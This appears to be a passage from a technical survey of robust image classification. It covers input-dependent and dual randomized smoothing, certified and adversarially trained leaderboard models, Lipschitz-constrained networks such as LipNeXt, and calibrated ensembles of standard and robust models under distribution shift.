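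On ImageNet the gain persists to larger $\sigma$. Clean accuracy is 74.4% at $\sigma=0.5$ and 56.0% at $\sigma=1$, compared with 57% and 44% in 2019. Part of this improvement must come from larger models, because the denoiser and classifier together have over 850 million parameters, many times more than the 50-layer network of Cohen and colleagues.

### Choosing the noise level for each image

The noise level that gives the largest certified radius varies a lot from image to image, so a single global level loses accuracy on some images and certificates on others. Choosing a level for each image could reduce these losses, but it can also invalidate the proof. The certificate at an image relies on every point in the surrounding ball using the same noise level. If a nearby point gets a different level, the classifier may give a different answer there. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent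 Randomized Smoothing* (2021) gives a counterexample in which one rule for choosing the level returns an invalid radius.

One repair is to store the test images. After certifying an image, the system gives every later input in the ball around it the same label and shrinks any later ball that would overlap that one. The guarantee then holds, but the system's answers depend on the order in which images arrive, and it can't process them in parallel.

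Dual Randomized Smoothing makes the choice of noise level itself robust. Sun and colleagues prove that a certificate remains valid if the noise level is constant within the certified ball, whatever happens outside it. Their system works in three steps:

1. A smoothed classifier chooses a noise level for the image, such as 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and certifies a radius $R_\sigma$ within which it would make the same choice.
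2. A second smoothed classifier uses the chosen noise to label the image and certifies a radius $R_c$.
3. The final radius is the smaller of the two. Each step gets half of the permitted chance of error.

For instance, if the choice of level is certified to a radius of 1.28 and the label to 0.58, the final radius is 0.58. The procedure took an average of 22.6 seconds per image on CIFAR-10, compared with 14.1 for ordinary smoothing.

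The table compares it with denoised smoothing at fixed noise levels, and with Multiscale, an earlier method that uses the largest noise level able to certify the image. All figures are percentages for CIFAR-10 with 10,000 votes.

| Method | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.25 | 86.6 | 57.0 | 35.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 38.2 | 19.5 | 0 | 0 |
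| Fixed σ = 1 | 48.0 | 32.2 | 25.2 | 14.5 | 7.3 | 4.9 |
| Dual, same classifier | 68.3 | 41.3 | 29.0 | 12.7 | 4.7 | 3.5 |
| Dual, fine-tuned classifier | 70.5 | 45.3 | 34.2 | 17.8 | 8.8 | 6.7 |
| Multiscale, fine-tuned denoiser | 76.5 | 39.2 | 28.5 | 16.0 | 7.9 | 5.3 |

The fine-tuned dual system beats Multiscale at every nonzero radius in the table, though its clean accuracy is 6 points lower. But fixed noise of 0.5, even without fine-tuning, does better than either dual system at every radius up to 1.25. The fine-tuned dual system is ahead only at 1.75 and 2.0, where noise of 0.5 can't certify anything. At those radii it slightly outperforms fixed noise of 1, and its clean accuracy is 22 points higher.

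The dual system does better on ImageNet. When fine-tuned, it has 74.0% clean accuracy, almost the same as the 74.4% for fixed noise of 0.5, and it also certifies 17.0% of images at radius 2. Fixed noise of 1 certifies 24.0% at that radius, but has only 56.0% clean accuracy. At radius 1, fixed noise of 0.5 is again ahead, certifying 52.4% of images compared with 48.0% for the dual system.

The chooser does not match or beat every fixed noise level, as a perfect one would, because it makes mistakes and its own certified radius can limit the final one. Certifying its choice over a large ball also requires heavy noise, so Sun and colleagues give it a noise level at least as high as any it can choose. It is therefore subject to the same trade-off between robustness and accuracy as the classifier.

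### Changing where the noise goes

Jin and colleagues, whose smoothed majority vote also adds noise to the network's weights, encourage small spectral norms, which are better according to their theory. A layer's spectral norm depends partly on how long its weight vectors are and partly on how closely they point in the same direction. Ordinary training already limits their length, so Jin and colleagues penalise similar directions, which they detect from correlations between the layer's outputs on noisy inputs. They report that this improves certified robustness and adds little training time. Their guarantee covers classifiers with two labels.

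Li added noise only to the 14 to 27 features that a network attacker controls directly, which include the ports and sizes of outgoing packets but not the server's replies. On two datasets, certified accuracy was up to 72 points higher than with noise on every feature. Most of that gap came from a mismatch between training and voting noise rather than from the choice of features, because the models had trained with noise only on the controllable features and were then tested with noise on all of them. Against models that trained and voted with noise on every feature, the advantage shrank to between 4 and 19 points on one dataset, and noise on a matched random set of features did about as well on average as noise on the controllable ones.

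## Leaderboards: the best published models across datasets

The radius sweeps mostly used modest networks with little or no added data, so the best robust models should lose less accuracy. For adversarial training, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) ranks published models by accuracy under AutoAttack, or under a stronger attack if one is known. It generally accepts only models with usable gradients, no randomness and no optimisation loop at prediction time, because defences that break these rules often just make attacks harder to compute. The ranking has not changed much lately. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* noted that the newest model in the ranking dated from 2024.

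### The best results so far

WideResNets trained by Wang and colleagues (2023) and Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) lead on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. A WideResNet-94-16, for example, has 94 layers and 16 times the basic width. On ImageNet, the leader is a Swin-L transformer that Xu and colleagues trained with a method called MIMIR.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the best deterministic certified l2 results. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the best certified results for smoothing. In Melis and colleagues' comparison of l-infinity guarantees, AD-CERT ranks first on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and SortNet at 8/255.

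A classifier that always gives the same answer can have a misleadingly high certified accuracy as well as average certified radius, so *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) recommends reading certified and clean accuracy together. On CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy would be 10% at every radius, higher than the 6.7% that the fine-tuned dual system of Sun and colleagues reaches at an l2 radius of 2.

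| Dataset | Norm, radius | Model | Parameters | Added data | Clean | Robust | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 8/255 | Bartoldson, WideResNet-94-16 | ≈370M | Generated | 93.7% | 73.7% | Attack |
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 8/255 | SortNet | – | None | 54.8% | 40.4% | Proof |
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 2/255 | AD-CERT, CNN7 | >10M | None | 79.2% | 65.1% | Proof |
| CIFAR-10 | l2, 0.5 | Wang, WideResNet-70-16 | ≈270M | Generated | 95.5% | 85.0% | Attack |
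| CIFAR-10 | l2, 0.5 | Hedayatnia, ResNet-110 and denoiser | – | None | 75.2% | 62.8% | Smoothing |
| CIFAR-10 | l2, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 512M | Generated | 92.7% | 81.7% | Proof |
| CIFAR-100 | l-infinity, 8/255 | Wang, WideResNet-70-16 | ≈270M | Generated | 75.2% | 42.7% | Attack |
| CIFAR-100 | l2, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 512M | Generated | 63.6% | 55.2% | Proof |
| ImageNet | l-infinity, 4/255 | MIMIR, Swin-L | ≈200M | None | 78.6% | 59.7% | Attack |
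| ImageNet | l2, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 2B | None | 57.0% | 41.2% | Proof |
| ImageNet | l2, 1 | LipNeXt | 2B | None | 41.0% | 22.4% | Proof |
| ImageNet | l2, 1 | Hedayatnia, BEiT-v2 and denoiser | 639M | Pretrained classifier | 79% | 64% | Smoothing |

In two pairs of CIFAR-10 rows, a certified model and an adversarially trained one share a norm and radius. At l-infinity 8/255, the best certified model has 39 points less clean accuracy than the best adversarially trained one. In the controlled comparison, the gap was 24 points. The wider gap here fits the earlier suspicion that using a single shared network favors certified training, although these models also differ in size and training data. At an l2 radius of 0.5, the smoothed model trails the adversarially trained one by 20 points in clean accuracy and 22 in robust accuracy.

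On ImageNet at radius 1, smoothing has much higher certified accuracy than LipNeXt. But it needs 10,000 votes per image, each from a 639-million-parameter system, while LipNeXt certifies an image in a single pass. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 ImageNet images, so their 64% result has a standard error of about five points.

Hedayatnia and colleagues correct a weakness of denoised smoothing. A denoiser estimates the noise in an image and subtracts it, leaving the original image plus $\sigma$ times the estimation error. They searched for noise that left the most damaging errors after denoising, then fine-tuned the classifier on those images. Compared with fine-tuning on random noise, this raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 1 from 42.8% to 46.6%, and clean accuracy from 72.8% to 75.2%. There is little sign of progress at radius 0.5, where SmoothAdv, a 2019 method that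 trains on attacks against the smoothed classifier, reaches 63.4% certified accuracy and 80.1% clean accuracy.

### More images and larger networks

Generated training images account for much of the recent progress in adversarial training. Researchers train a diffusion model on the dataset, use it to produce labelled images, and add these to the adversarial training data. The four entries below come from the tables of Croce and colleagues, and all use a WideResNet-70-16 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Sven Gowal and colleagues trained the first two in 2020, and Rebuffi and colleagues trained the third in 2021. Each cell shows clean and robust accuracy.

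| Training images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset only (Gowal, 2020) | 85.3 / 57.1 | 60.9 / 30.0 |
| Plus extra photographs (Gowal, 2020) | 91.1 / 65.9 | 69.2 / 36.9 |
| Plus generated images (Rebuffi, 2021) | 88.5 / 64.2 | 63.6 / 34.6 |
| Plus images from a better generator (Wang, 2023) | 93.3 / 70.7 | 75.2 / 42.7 |

Wang and colleagues' model, trained with images from a generator that was itself trained only on CIFAR-10, beats the model trained on extra photographs. The training recipes also differ, so the data may not explain the whole gain. Still, a gain from generated images is what one would expect if overfitting causes much of the loss, as Yang and colleagues' experiments suggest, because a network that keeps receiving new images has less opportunity to memorise them.

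Larger networks help mainly when there is enough data. Without added images, Gowal and colleagues' WideResNet-70-16 is only 0.3 points more robust than their WideResNet-34-20, and slightly less accurate. With Wang and colleagues' generated images, moving from a WideResNet-28-10 to a WideResNet-70-16 adds 3.4 points of robust accuracy and 0.8 points of clean accuracy.

Bartoldson and colleagues studied how to divide computation between network size and data. They fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict robust accuracy from network size, the number of training images and the quality of the generated ones. Their WideResNet-82-8 has about 80 million parameters, less than a third as many as Wang and colleagues' largest network, but its robust accuracy is 0.9 points higher and its clean accuracy is nearly the same. The formulas also predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near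 90% as computation increases. In a small test, people also failed on some attacked images because the attack had made the original label doubtful.

On ImageNet, newer architectures and pretraining made more difference. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 from 2020 has 64.0% clean and 35.0% robust accuracy, compared with 78.6% and 59.7% for the Swin-L. The MIMIR method pretrains the network to fill in hidden parts of images. Smoothing also benefits from pretraining because it can use a strong existing classifier. The BEiT-large classifier common in denoised smoothing scores 88.6% on ImageNet before smoothing, according to *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025). Sun and colleagues measured clean accuracies for denoised smoothing that are about 14 points lower at $\sigma=0.5$ and 33 points lower at $\sigma=1$.

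### How a Lipschitz constant turns a score gap into a radius

SortNet, LiResNet, BRONet and LipNeXt all obtain certificates by limiting how fast the network's scores can change. The limit is the Lipschitz constant $L$. Moving the input by a distance $\|\delta\|$ can move the list of scores $F$ by at most $L\|\delta\|$:

$$\|F(x+\delta)-F(x)\|_2\le L\,\|\delta\|_2 .$$

If the highest score is $F_1(x)$ and the second highest is $F_2(x)$, the answer cannot change within an l2 radius of

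$$R=\frac{F_1(x)-F_2(x)}{\sqrt2\,L},$$

as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain. The $\sqrt2$ covers the worst case, in which the top score falls and its rival rises by the same amount. When the list of scores moves a distance of 1 in that direction, each of the two changes by $1/\sqrt2$, and the gap closes by $\sqrt2$. With $L=1$ and scores of 3 and 2, the certified radius is therefore 0.71. In the l-infinity norm, every score can change by the full $L\|\delta\|$ at once, so the divisor is $2L$ and the same gap certifies a radius of 0.5. SortNet uses a constant of this kind.

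The formula is useless for most ordinary networks because multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid but usually very loose bound for the whole network. Ten layers that can each double a distance give $L\le 2^{10}=1{,}024$, and a score gap of 3 then certifies a radius of only 0.002. Lipschitz-constrained networks are designed to have a constant of 1 in every layer, so that the product is also 1. For a linear layer, the constant in the l2 norm is the spectral norm. Orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length, have a spectral norm of exactly 1.

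The networks differ in how they control the Lipschitz constant. LiResNet estimates it for each block of layers and adds a penalty to the loss. BRONet builds its layers from reflections, which are orthogonal for any parameter values. LipNeXt starts with orthogonal matrices and updates them only in ways that keep them orthogonal. It also replaces convolutions with shifts that move some of the features one position sideways, up or down. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if its kernel has one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or $-1$, which makes it a shift with a possible change of sign. Shifts need no parameters and little computation, which helped Hu and colleagues train networks of up to two billion parameters.

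A Lipschitz constant $L$ of 1 does not guarantee large certificates, because the top two scores may be almost equal, so training must also reward a gap between them. Brau and colleagues describe one suitable loss, $\max(0,\sqrt2L\epsilon-M)$, where $M$ is the correct label's score minus the highest other score. The loss reaches zero once the image has a certificate of radius $\epsilon$.

These constraints make it hard to fit varied data, and earlier Lipschitz networks did poorly on ImageNet. Hu and colleagues compare clean and certified accuracy there:

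| Network | Parameters | l2 radius 36/255 | l2 radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51M | 45.6 / 35.0 | 18.8 / 14.2 |
| BRONet | 86M | 49.3 / 37.6 | – |
| BRONet, generated images | 86M | 52.3 / 40.7 | – |
| LipNeXt | 2B | 57.0 / 41.2 | 41.0 / 22.4 |

At the small radius, generated images raised BRONet's certified accuracy by 3.1 points. LipNeXt has 23 times as many parameters and uses no generated images. Its certified accuracy is only half a point higher, but its clean accuracy is 4.7 points higher. At radius 1, LipNeXt has more than twice the clean accuracy of LiResNet.

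On CIFAR-10, adding parameters without adding data can reduce certified accuracy. Going from 64 to 256 million parameters raised LipNeXt's clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0%, but lowered its certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. With generated images, the 256-million-parameter network reached 88.2% clean and 54.9% certified accuracy. Doubling its size raised clean accuracy to 92.7%, but certified accuracy to only 55.8%.

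### Classes, resolution and radius

The best standard models that *VanillaBench* uses for reference have clean accuracies of 99.5% on CIFAR-10, 96.1% on CIFAR-100 and 91.0% on ImageNet. A narrower comparison includes only robust models whose exact architecture also has a published standard accuracy.

| Dataset, norm, radius | Models with an exact match | Mean clean loss, same architecture | Mean clean loss, ten most robust against best standard |
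|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l2, 0.5 | 9 | 4.0 points | 5.7 points |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, 8/255 | 41 | 7.9 points | 5.9 points |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity, 8/255 | 10 | 14.0 points | 21.2 points |
| ImageNet, l-infinity, 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 points | 13.1 points |

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same image size and number of training images, and the radius here is also the same. For a given architecture, the loss is nearly twice as large on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes. This may be partly because CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 for CIFAR-10.

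Hu and colleagues provide a more controlled test of the number of classes by training the same one-billion-parameter LipNeXt design for radius 1 on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and on a random 400. Using 400 classes instead of 1,000 raised clean accuracy from 40.2% to 51.7% and certified accuracy from 21.1% to 30.0%. A standard model would also be more accurate on 400 classes, so only part of this difference is due to training for robustness. Radius matters at least as much, since the two-billion-parameter design loses 16 points of clean accuracy when trained for radius 1 instead of 36/255.

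In each of these comparisons, the datasets differ in more than resolution. Within an architecture, the loss is smaller on ImageNet than on CIFAR-100 even though ImageNet has far more classes, but ImageNet also has a much bigger training set and half the attack radius. Resolution also changes what a radius means. An l2 change of length 1, spread evenly, moves each value by 4.6 brightness steps on a 32 by 32 colour image but only 0.7 steps on a 224 by 224 one. An l2 radius of 1 is therefore a milder requirement on ImageNet in this respect, whereas an l-infinity radius allows the same change to each value at any resolution.

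### Uneven entries and missing failures

Researchers choose which models to submit and rarely submit failures, so the averages describe published defences and may be better than what someone else would get with the same methods. Submissions also differ in data, computation and architecture all at once, so readers cannot tell from a higher rank which of these helped.

The choice of attack can change the ranking. MeanSparse, which modifies an already trained network, scores 75.3% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and is the most robust model in *VanillaBench*. Croce and colleagues also count other attacks in their tables, which lowers its score to 73.1%, below the 73.7% of Bartoldson and colleagues' model.

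The standard baselines are uneven too. Of the 184 architecture matches in *VanillaBench*, 94 use a related network because nobody has published a standard accuracy for the exact one. For example, *VanillaBench* compares the WideResNet-70-16 with the much smaller WideResNet-40-8, which scores 95.3% on CIFAR-10. MeanSparse has 0.2 points more clean accuracy than this baseline at an l2 radius of 0.5. This is weak evidence that robustness doesn't reduce clean accuracy at that radius, since a standard WideResNet-70-16 might well be more accurate than the smaller network.

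### How far the clean-accuracy gap has narrowed

Better adversarial training has raised robust accuracy and narrowed the gap in clean accuracy. The WideResNet-28-10 allows a comparison over time on one architecture at 8/255. Its standard accuracies in *VanillaBench* are 96.0% on CIFAR-10 and 80.8% on CIFAR-100. The robust versions are by Hendrycks and colleagues (2019) and Cui and colleagues (2024).

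| Dataset | Hendrycks: clean / robust | Gap to standard | Cui: clean / robust | Gap to standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.1 / 54.9 | 8.9 points | 92.2 / 67.7 | 3.8 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.2 / 28.4 | 21.5 points | 73.9 / 39.2 | 6.9 points |

The true gaps are probably larger than the recent figures suggest, because the standard baselines were trained with older recipes. A standard WideResNet-28-10 trained with today's data and augmentation could also improve, especially on CIFAR-100, where it has more room for improvement. Extra images helped the standard model of Raghunathan and colleagues. New training methods are still producing gains. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports higher clean and robust accuracy than ordinary PGD training, using a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet-28-10.

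Progress has been less steady when measured against the best standard model of each year. On CIFAR-10, the average robust model was 6.4 points behind in 2018, 14.9 behind in 2020 and 8.1 behind in 2024. The gap initially widened because standard models improved quickly. On ImageNet, the gap shrank from 25.0 points in 2019 to 13.7 in 2024, partly because researchers moved to larger and newer architectures.

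Certified models have narrowed the gap to standard models at small l2 radii, where LipNeXt comes within seven points of the best standard model on CIFAR-10. They have gained much less at l-infinity 8/255. AD-CERT is 5 points more accurate on clean images than pure IBP training but certifies only 0.6 points more, and even SortNet remains about 45 points below the best standard model. Among models tested by attack, the largest remaining gap is on CIFAR-100. *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) made the biggest recent gain there by mixing a standard model with a robust one, which raised clean accuracy from 75.2% to 83.1% and lowered robust accuracy by 0.9 points.

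## Calibrated ensembles under natural distribution shift

Before Bai and colleagues mixed a standard and a robust model on CIFAR-100, Kumar and colleagues had tried a similar combination on distribution shift, where the data change between training and use. For instance, an animal classifier trained on photographs from some wildlife cameras may have to label photographs from cameras in other places. In this work, a "robust" model is one that handles such changes, and there is no attacker. Methods that raise accuracy on shifted data often lower it on ordinary data, meaning new examples from the same source as the training set. Kumar and colleagues aimed to build an ensemble, without using any shifted data, that was as accurate as the standard model on ordinary data and as accurate as the robust model on shifted data.

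### Matching confidence before averaging

The method has three steps:

1. Run the standard model on held-out ordinary data and find the temperature at which its average confidence equals its accuracy.
2. Do the same for the robust model, which gets its own temperature.
3. For each new input, divide each model's scores by its temperature, convert them to probabilities, average the two lists and predict the label with the highest average.

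If $f_{\text{std}}$ and $f_{\text{rob}}$ are the two models' scores, the ensemble's probabilities are

$$p(x)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{f_{\text{std}}(x)}{T_{\text{std}}}\right)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{f_{\text{rob}}(x)}{T_{\text{rob}}}\right).$$

A binary search finds each temperature quickly. Kumar and colleagues used only 500 held-out examples, which worked fairly well even for ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

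Suppose there are two labels, A and B. The standard model gives A a probability of 0.99, and the robust model gives B a probability of 0.80. The plain average for A is $(0.99+0.20)/2=0.595$, so the ensemble picks A. Now suppose the standard model is overconfident and its probability for A should be only 0.70. Temperature scaling with a temperature of about 5.4 makes that correction. The average for A drops to $(0.70+0.20)/2=0.45$, and the ensemble picks B.

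### When adding scores is the best combination

Kumar and colleagues prove that, under three assumptions, adding the calibrated scores of the two models gives the lowest error of any rule that uses only their outputs. This is their Proposition 4.1, and it assumes the following:

- **Conditional independence.** Among inputs with the same true label, one model's output carries no information about the other's.
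- **Calibration.** Among inputs that receive a particular list of probabilities from a model, the labels occur with exactly those frequencies.
- **Balanced classes.** Every label is equally common.

The proof uses Bayes' rule. If $s$ and $r$ are the scores of the standard and robust models, conditional independence gives

$$P(y\mid s,r)\;\propto\;\frac{P(y\mid s)\,P(y\mid r)}{P(y)} .$$

When the classes are balanced, the denominator is the same for every label, and calibration makes the two factors equal to the models' probabilities. The best prediction is therefore the label with the highest product of probabilities, which also has the highest sum of scores. In the example, the calibrated odds in favour of B are $\frac{0.3}{0.7}\times\frac{0.8}{0.2}=1.7$. If the classes are unbalanced, one must also subtract the logarithm of each label's frequency from its summed score.

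The first two assumptions are strong. A blurred photograph is hard for both models, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent. Temperature scaling only matches average confidence to average accuracy, which is much weaker than the calibration used in the proof.

The proposition also concerns adding scores, which is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, whereas the method averages probabilities. With two models and two labels, both rules give the same answer, because each picks the label favored by the model with the larger gap between its two probabilities. With three labels they can differ. Suppose one model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, and the other gives 0.02, 0.28 and 0.70. Averaging picks A, at 0.36, while multiplying picks B, the only label to which neither model gives a very low probability. On the 14 shifted datasets, averaging calibrated probabilities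 gave a mean accuracy of 74.7% and adding calibrated scores gave 74.4%. Most of the difference came from ImageNet-R, a dataset of artistic renditions.

### Missing, suppressed and reversed features

Temperatures fitted on ordinary data may be wrong on shifted data, so Proposition 4.1 does not directly cover the shifted case. Kumar and colleagues analyse three idealised shifts, in which the standard model relies on features that predict the label in the training data but may not elsewhere.

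In the first case, the shifted images lack the features that the standard model relies on. For example, one dataset has black bears and sloth bears in its training images, but brown bears and polar bears in its shifted images. A standard model may have learned to look for the sloth bear's shaggy mane, which brown bears and polar bears lack. In the idealised version, it then gives every label the same score. Adding the same score to every label doesn't change their ranking, so the ensemble gives the same answers as the robust model.

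A shift can also suppress features, as when a satellite image shows fewer of the local details that helped in the training countries. The analysis assumes that both models' confidence is then wrong by the same factor, so multiplying all scores by one constant would recalibrate them. This wouldn't change which label has the highest total, so the ensemble is still the best combination and at least as accurate as either member. Proposition 4.2 extends this result to any mixture of missing and suppressed features.

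A feature is harmful when the shift reverses its correlation with the label. In the Waterbirds dataset, waterbirds mostly appear against water in training and against land in the shifted images, so a model that relies on the background is often wrong. A high score from the standard model is then evidence against that label. The best rule would subtract the standard model's scores, but the ensemble adds them. Suppose the robust model favours "waterbird" by 2 points. The ensemble still answers "waterbird" if the standard model favours "landbird" by 1 point, but switches to "landbird" if that lead is 3 points, even though the larger lead makes "waterbird" more likely. By Proposition 4.3, the ensemble's accuracy under such a shift lies between those of its members.

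The results for shifted data also require the class frequencies to stay the same. If those frequencies change substantially, the ensemble may do worse than the robust model even without a reversed feature.

### Results on fourteen shifts

Kumar and colleagues used pairs of models that earlier researchers had trained. Eleven of the shifts are natural changes of place, subtype or style, and three have deliberately reversed features. The robust models came from five methods, some of which left out misleading inputs such as location, while others trained only the last layer of a pretrained network. For ImageNet, the robust model was CLIP, a network trained on captioned images that can match a photograph to a class name without further training.

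Each cell below shows the percentage accuracy on ordinary data, then on shifted data. For the last three datasets, shifted accuracy is accuracy on the worst-performing group of examples.

| Dataset and shift | Standard | Robust | Calibrated ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17, new animal subtypes | 96.9 / 77.7 | 97.0 / 82.2 | 97.2 / 82.2 |
| Landcover, satellite data from Africa | 76.9 / 55.7 | 72.7 / 60.4 | 77.2 / 60.8 |
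| iWildCam, new camera locations | 82.4 / 61.1 | 81.8 / 63.0 | 84.0 / 66.3 |
| ImageNet, artistic renditions | 81.7 / 52.4 | 68.4 / 77.5 | 82.0 / 77.9 |
| ImageNet, sketches | 81.7 / 40.5 | 68.4 / 48.2 | 82.0 / 52.3 |
| MNLI, reversed negation words | 82.9 / 65.5 | 81.5 / 77.4 | 82.8 / 73.2 |
| Waterbirds, reversed backgrounds | 88.3 / 60.4 | 93.2 / 88.1 | 92.9 / 81.1 |
| CivilComments, reversed mentions of religion | 92.8 / 56.8 | 86.3 / 84.2 | 91.4 / 71.8 |

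The ensemble succeeds most clearly on ImageNet with artistic renditions as the shifted data. The standard model is 13 points more accurate than the robust model on ordinary photographs and 25 points less accurate on renditions, yet the ensemble slightly beats the better of the two on both. Over the 11 natural shifts, the ensemble averages 90.3% accuracy on ordinary data and 74.5% on shifted data, compared with 88.7% and 65.2% for the standard model and 86.8% and 72.3% for the robust model.

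These averages include some pairs with no trade-off. On three of the nine ordinary datasets behind the natural shifts, the robust model was at least as accurate as the standard one. On ImageNet-V2, a newer set of ordinary photographs, the robust CLIP model was 10 points less accurate than the standard one, even though the comparison counts this set as shifted data.

Any two models might also do better than one, so Kumar and colleagues compared different pairs of calibrated models on six datasets. A standard and a robust model together averaged 91.8% accuracy on ordinary data and 76.5% on shifted data, compared with 89.7% and 76.2% for two robust models and 90.7% and 68.8% for two standard models. The mixed pair therefore improves on two robust models mainly on ordinary data, by 2.1 points, and by only 0.3 points on shifted data.

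Kumar and colleagues also compared their calibrated ensemble with self-training on extra unlabelled data. On the three datasets where both were available, the ensemble was slightly more accurate on ordinary data. On shifted data, it led by 0.7 points on one dataset and trailed by 0.2 and 1.1 on the others. These differences are comparable to the variation between runs. The ensemble needs no unlabelled data, but it runs two models for every input, while self-training produces a single model.

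### Calibration against tuned weights

An alternative is to weight the models, choosing the weights that maximise accuracy on held-out ordinary data. The table compares this method with plain and calibrated averaging, using means over the datasets.

| Method | Ordinary data | Natural shifts (11) | Reversed features (3) | All shifts (14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 88.6% | 65.2% | 60.9% | 64.3% |
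| Robust model | 86.9% | 72.3% | 83.2% | 74.6% |
| Plain average | 89.4% | 73.4% | 71.8% | 73.1% |
| Tuned weights | 90.2% | 72.1% | 72.1% | 72.1% |
| Calibrated average | 90.0% | 74.5% | 75.4% | 74.7% |

Tuned weights have the best ordinary accuracy and the worst shifted accuracy of the three ensembles. The standard model is usually more accurate on ordinary data, so tuning tends to give it too much weight. On ImageNet, tuned weights on the probabilities gave 82.3% ordinary accuracy, compared with 82.0% for calibration, but 64.0% accuracy on renditions, compared with 77.9%. Calibration uses the same held-out data to correct each model's confidence, without comparing the models' accuracy.

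The benefit of calibration over plain averaging is uneven. The mean gain across the 14 shifts is 1.6 points, but nearly all of it comes from gains of 14.2 points on Waterbirds and 7.4 on DomainNet, where the shift is from drawings to photographs. On the ten natural shifts other than DomainNet, calibration adds only about half a point on average. On CivilComments, it lowers accuracy under shift from 76.0% to 71.8%.

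Calibration matters most in cases like DomainNet, where the standard model's expected calibration error was 8.5% on drawings and 29.5% on photographs before calibration. A plain average therefore gave that model's wrong answers too much influence. *Calibrated Ensembles*, an earlier version of the work with six datasets, found that plain averaging already kept the standard model's accuracy on the original distribution and lost only a little of the robust model's accuracy under shift, a loss that calibration recovered.

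Across all 14 shifts, the calibrated ensemble barely beats the robust model, 74.7% to 74.6%, because its gains on natural shifts and its losses on reversed features almost cancel. Someone who expects reversed features and cares only about accuracy on shifted data would do better to use the robust model alone.

### Why it helps when calibration fails

The fitted temperatures do not keep the models calibrated under shift. After fitting, the average calibration error was 1.6% for the standard model and 2.3% for the robust one on ordinary data, but 11.3% and 6.8% on shifted data.

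The robust model is usually the more confident of the two on shifted data, but the ensemble can work even when it is less confident, as Landcover shows. On the African data, the standard model had an average confidence of 72.0% and an accuracy of 55.7%, while the robust model had an average confidence of 66.0% and an accuracy of 60.4%. The ensemble still reached 60.8% accuracy.

The robust model can correct many of the standard model's errors if the standard model is unsure on those inputs, even if it is more confident than the robust model on average. The analysis of suppressed features also shows that a confidence error shared by both models does no harm when their scores are added. Neither argument guarantees a gain on a new dataset, because both depend on how the confidence errors are distributed.

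### Other tests of the idea

Several other studies combine a pretrained CLIP model with a copy fine-tuned on ImageNet. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) appeared at about the same time as Kumar and colleagues' work and independently of it. It averages the two models' parameters to produce a single network, which takes half the computation of averaging their outputs. Averaging parameters requires both models to have the same architecture, whereas a calibrated ensemble can combine different architectures.

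*Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023) provides independent evidence that matching the models' confidence helps. Lin, Tan and colleagues found that CLIP was well calibrated on shifted data but the fine-tuned copy was highly overconfident, which skewed the average towards the copy's mistakes. Fine-tuning with methods that prevent overconfidence raised the average accuracy on five ImageNet variants by about 1.9 points. They changed the training instead of fitting temperatures, and averaged parameters instead of probabilities, so the result supports matching confidence in general more than the specific calibrated-ensemble method.

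Lin and colleagues also found many images that the combined model labelled correctly although both members were wrong. Suppose a dog with brown fur stands on grass. One model associates grass with cows and scores dog, cow and camel at 0.4, 0.6 and 0. The other associates brown fur with camels and scores the same labels at 0.4, 0 and 0.6. The averages are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so the combined model correctly predicts "dog". Averaging two models that rely on different misleading features can therefore correct the errors of both, provided that neither is so confident that it dominates the average.

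*Understanding Overadaptation in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives a theoretical explanation, for linear models with more parameters than data points, of why averaging a fine-tuned model with its pretrained version can improve performance on the new task as well as preserve earlier abilities. Fine-tuning can adapt too much to the new data, and averaging balances two sources of error, bias and variance.

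Zhu, Cui and Zhang (2024), in *Robust Fine-tuning of Zero-shot Models via Variance Reduction*, challenge the claim that a fixed average removes the trade-off. For one CLIP model, ordinary accuracy peaked when the fine-tuned copy had half the weight, but shifted accuracy peaked when it had 30%. They therefore choose a weight for each image. They first collect the training images that CLIP gets wrong and the fine-tuned copy gets right, then measure the distance $d$ from a new image's features to that collection. The fine-tuned copy receives the weight

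$$w=\frac{1}{1+e^{(d-a)/b}} .$$

With their settings of $a=1.5$ and $b=0.6$, the weight is 0.70 at a distance of 1 and 0.30 at a distance of 2. On this model, setting the weight separately for each image gave 82.3% accuracy on ordinary data and 61.8% on shifted data, compared with 82.2% and 60.2% for a fixed average of outputs. The fixed average was also more accurate than either member on both kinds of data. Zhu and colleagues thus show that using one weight for all images loses some accuracy, which is compatible with the results of Kumar and colleagues.

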